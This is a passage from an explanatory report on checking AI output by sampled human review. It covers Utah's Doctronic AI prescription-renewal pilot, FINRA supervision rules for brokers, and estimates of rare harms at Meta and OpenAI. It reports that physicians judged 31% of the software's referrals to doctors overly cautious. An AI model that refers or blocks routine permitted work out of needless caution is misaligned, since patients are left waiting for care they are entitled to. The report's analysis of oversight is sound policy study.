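By the rule of three, finding no faults in 250 cases still allows a fault rate of up to 1.2%. Under the original rule, those 250 cases could have been spread over about 190 drugs, little more than one each, so reviewers could easily have missed a dangerous recurring fault with one class of drug. Under the new rule, the 1.2% bound applies to each group. If the reviewing physicians caught only a third of faults, the bound would be 3.6%.

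Phase two suits prescriptions much better than conversation. A renewal supplies pills for one to three months, so a physician who finds a mistake two days later can still stop the patient from taking most of the doses. The pharmacist also sees the prescription, labeled as AI-generated, before the patient gets the medicine, and can refer it to a physician. A user who asks a chatbot whether to take a tablet tonight has neither protection.

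The statistical evidence could be thin by phase three. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians read 5% of them, the fault rate could still be as high as about 6% after a month in which they found no faults. They would need a year without finding any to bring that upper limit down to 0.5%.

### What Utah's physicians found

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

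A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This measure is generous because the second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but apparently nobody rechecked the 91% that the first physician had approved, where any faults that physician missed would be. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent review.

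Even taken at face value, the remaining 3% is imprecise. If there had been 250 recommendations, it would be seven or eight cases, with a confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%. It also isn't a fault rate in the sense used for the health chatbot, because a physician who wants a blood test hasn't necessarily found an error.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. The comparison is sensible because some disagreement among doctors is normal, and the state now expects companies to publish it under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. But agreement is easy to reach when nearly every request is routine. Two reviewers who each approved a random 95% of requests without reading them would agree 90.5% of the time. The regulatory agreement's benchmarks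 for phase one are the approval rate, the rate at which physicians agree, and technical success. None of these measures how many faults the physicians catch, which planting some bad recommendations would have measured.

The evidence on harm is more reassuring. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated disagreements between its software and physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Physicians were approving every renewal at the time, so this record describes the software and the physicians together. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

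Fierce Healthcare reports that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began, although the company had hoped to move faster. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. The initial 12-month term ended in October 2026. There appears to be no public announcement of an extension or a move to phase two, so the latest confirmed arrangement is phase one, in which a physician approves every renewal.

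### The medical board's objections

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every refill is a clinical decision that requires a fresh look at the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without that review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians also objected to letting an AI system approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

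The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a physician was reviewing every refill and that the pilot was therefore already operating at the standard of care. This is a good answer about phase one, but it doesn't address the objection to phases two and three, which were the purpose of the pilot.

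The board's strongest point may be that a reviewer can lack the information needed to catch an error. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that the database shows which prescriptions a patient has filled, but not necessarily recent laboratory results, a new kidney diagnosis or a pregnancy. A physician who reviews the case from the same record can't see these either. The AI system and the physician may then agree on a renewal that is wrong. Reviewing a larger sample would do little to reveal such errors, because the physician would catch almost none of them.

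The office nevertheless recommended encouraging patients to share their full medical records rather than requiring them to. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a requirement might exclude the people the service could help most. The office added that ordinary renewals often get little individual attention, and that Utah's pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without asking the prescriber. It conceded that the comparison isn't a complete defence, since a local pharmacist may know the patient.

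In response to some of the criticism, the state removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches. The memorandum also proposed extra questions and regular physician visits for people on blood thinners. It proposed removing a clause in which Doctronic disclaimed liability for malpractice.

Newer pilots have stricter terms. In October 2026 Utah approved three more that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). For pilots in which software diagnoses and treats a condition, such as mild acne, the state's published rules initially require two independent physicians to approve every prescription. To advance, the company needs at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and no missed safety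 stops. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of the 95% threshold, though its 97% would meet it. Later, physicians must review a sample of at least 10% of cases each month, and a severe adverse event returns the service to full review.

### What brokers may post without approval

The American securities industry settled a similar question years before chatbots by dividing brokerage firms' written messages mainly by audience. Under Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees these firms, a message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication. A registered principal, a supervisor who has passed a qualifying examination, must generally approve it before the firm uses it.

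Prior approval works for a brochure but not for an exchange of comments online. FINRA's 2010 guidance on social media required it for static content, such as a profile page, but not for interactive content, such as a live discussion. Rule 2210 now exempts posts in interactive online forums from prior approval if the firm supervises them as it supervises correspondence.

Rule 3110 governs that supervision. A firm may decide how much to review based on risk, and guidance from 2007 describes searching messages for suspicious words, sampling them at random, or doing both. Doing both is close to the weighted sampling described above. FINRA also requires a record of who reviewed a message, when, and what the firm did about any serious problem. In its commentary on the rule, FINRA adds that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review", a standard that several of the laws on AI lack.

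In 2024, FINRA said in its published answers to firms' questions that a firm is responsible for its communications whether a person or an AI system writes them. A chatbot's messages may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. A reply generated for one customer therefore looks like correspondence, which the firm can supervise by sampling. A stored answer that the chatbot shows to thousands looks more like a retail communication, which a principal would have to approve first.

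The precedent has limits for medical advice. Brokers type at human speed, can lose their licences and can learn from a reprimand. Financial losses from bad advice are also easier to reverse than the harm from an overdose.

### Estimating very rare events

Social media platforms use samples to estimate how much harmful material gets past their moderators. Meta, which owns Facebook, measures prevalence, the share of all views that land on content that breaks its rules. It samples views and has reviewers label what people saw. YouTube publishes a similar figure, which was 0.16% to 0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020. Counting views gives more weight to a post that a million people saw than to one that nobody did. Each reply from a private chatbot has one reader, so counting views is the same as counting replies.

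For some kinds of violation, Meta has sampled more heavily where it expects to find them and corrected for this afterwards. Even so, terrorist content has been so rare in its samples that it could publish only an upper limit, such as 0.05% of views. By the rule of three, supporting a limit that low requires a sample of about 6,000 views with no terrorist content.

OpenAI faced the same difficulty in October 2025 when it estimated how often people talk to ChatGPT about suicide. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

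At a rate of 1 in 2,000, a random sample of 300 messages has about a 14% chance of containing one such message, and finding 100 would take a sample of about 200,000. Software therefore has to do most of the searching, and its mistakes largely determine the estimate. A detector that finds 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others would flag 0.145% of all messages, nearly three times the true share of 0.05%. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its figures significantly.

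These figures count users in danger, so they don't measure how often the model answers badly. To measure that, OpenAI tested its models on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. Because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty, the remaining 9% isn't the fault rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated replies to conversations about mental health agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so even a perfect sample would leave some doubt about how many replies were faulty.

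### Who a sample doesn't protect

If the health chatbot tells a user the wrong dose, the user can't count on a reviewer noticing. If a reviewer does notice, the operator can at least contact that user and look for the same mistake in other conversations.

Sampling is weakest at catching rare faults, which can be the most serious. Suppose 1 reply in 100,000 contains advice that could kill someone. The chatbot would send 2.4 such replies a day, and a daily sample of 300 would include one about every 11 months. By then the chatbot would have sent about 800, and the reviewer might not recognise the one in the sample. Weighted sampling helps if the operator knows which topics are risky, as it might with blood thinners, but not if nobody has thought of the danger. Complaints and reports of injuries may reveal such faults sooner.

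Reading conversations also reduces users' privacy. Someone who has one ten-reply conversation a week with the health chatbot has a nearly 48% chance that the sample will include at least one of their replies within a year, and the reviewer needs to see the surrounding conversation to judge it. Removing names helps, but a rare illness and a home town can identify a person. Asking for consent is fairer, but people who agree may have different conversations from those who refuse, in which case the estimate would no longer describe everyone. Weighting the sample towards risk makes the privacy problem worse, because the conversations that most need checking are often the ones people would least want a stranger to read.
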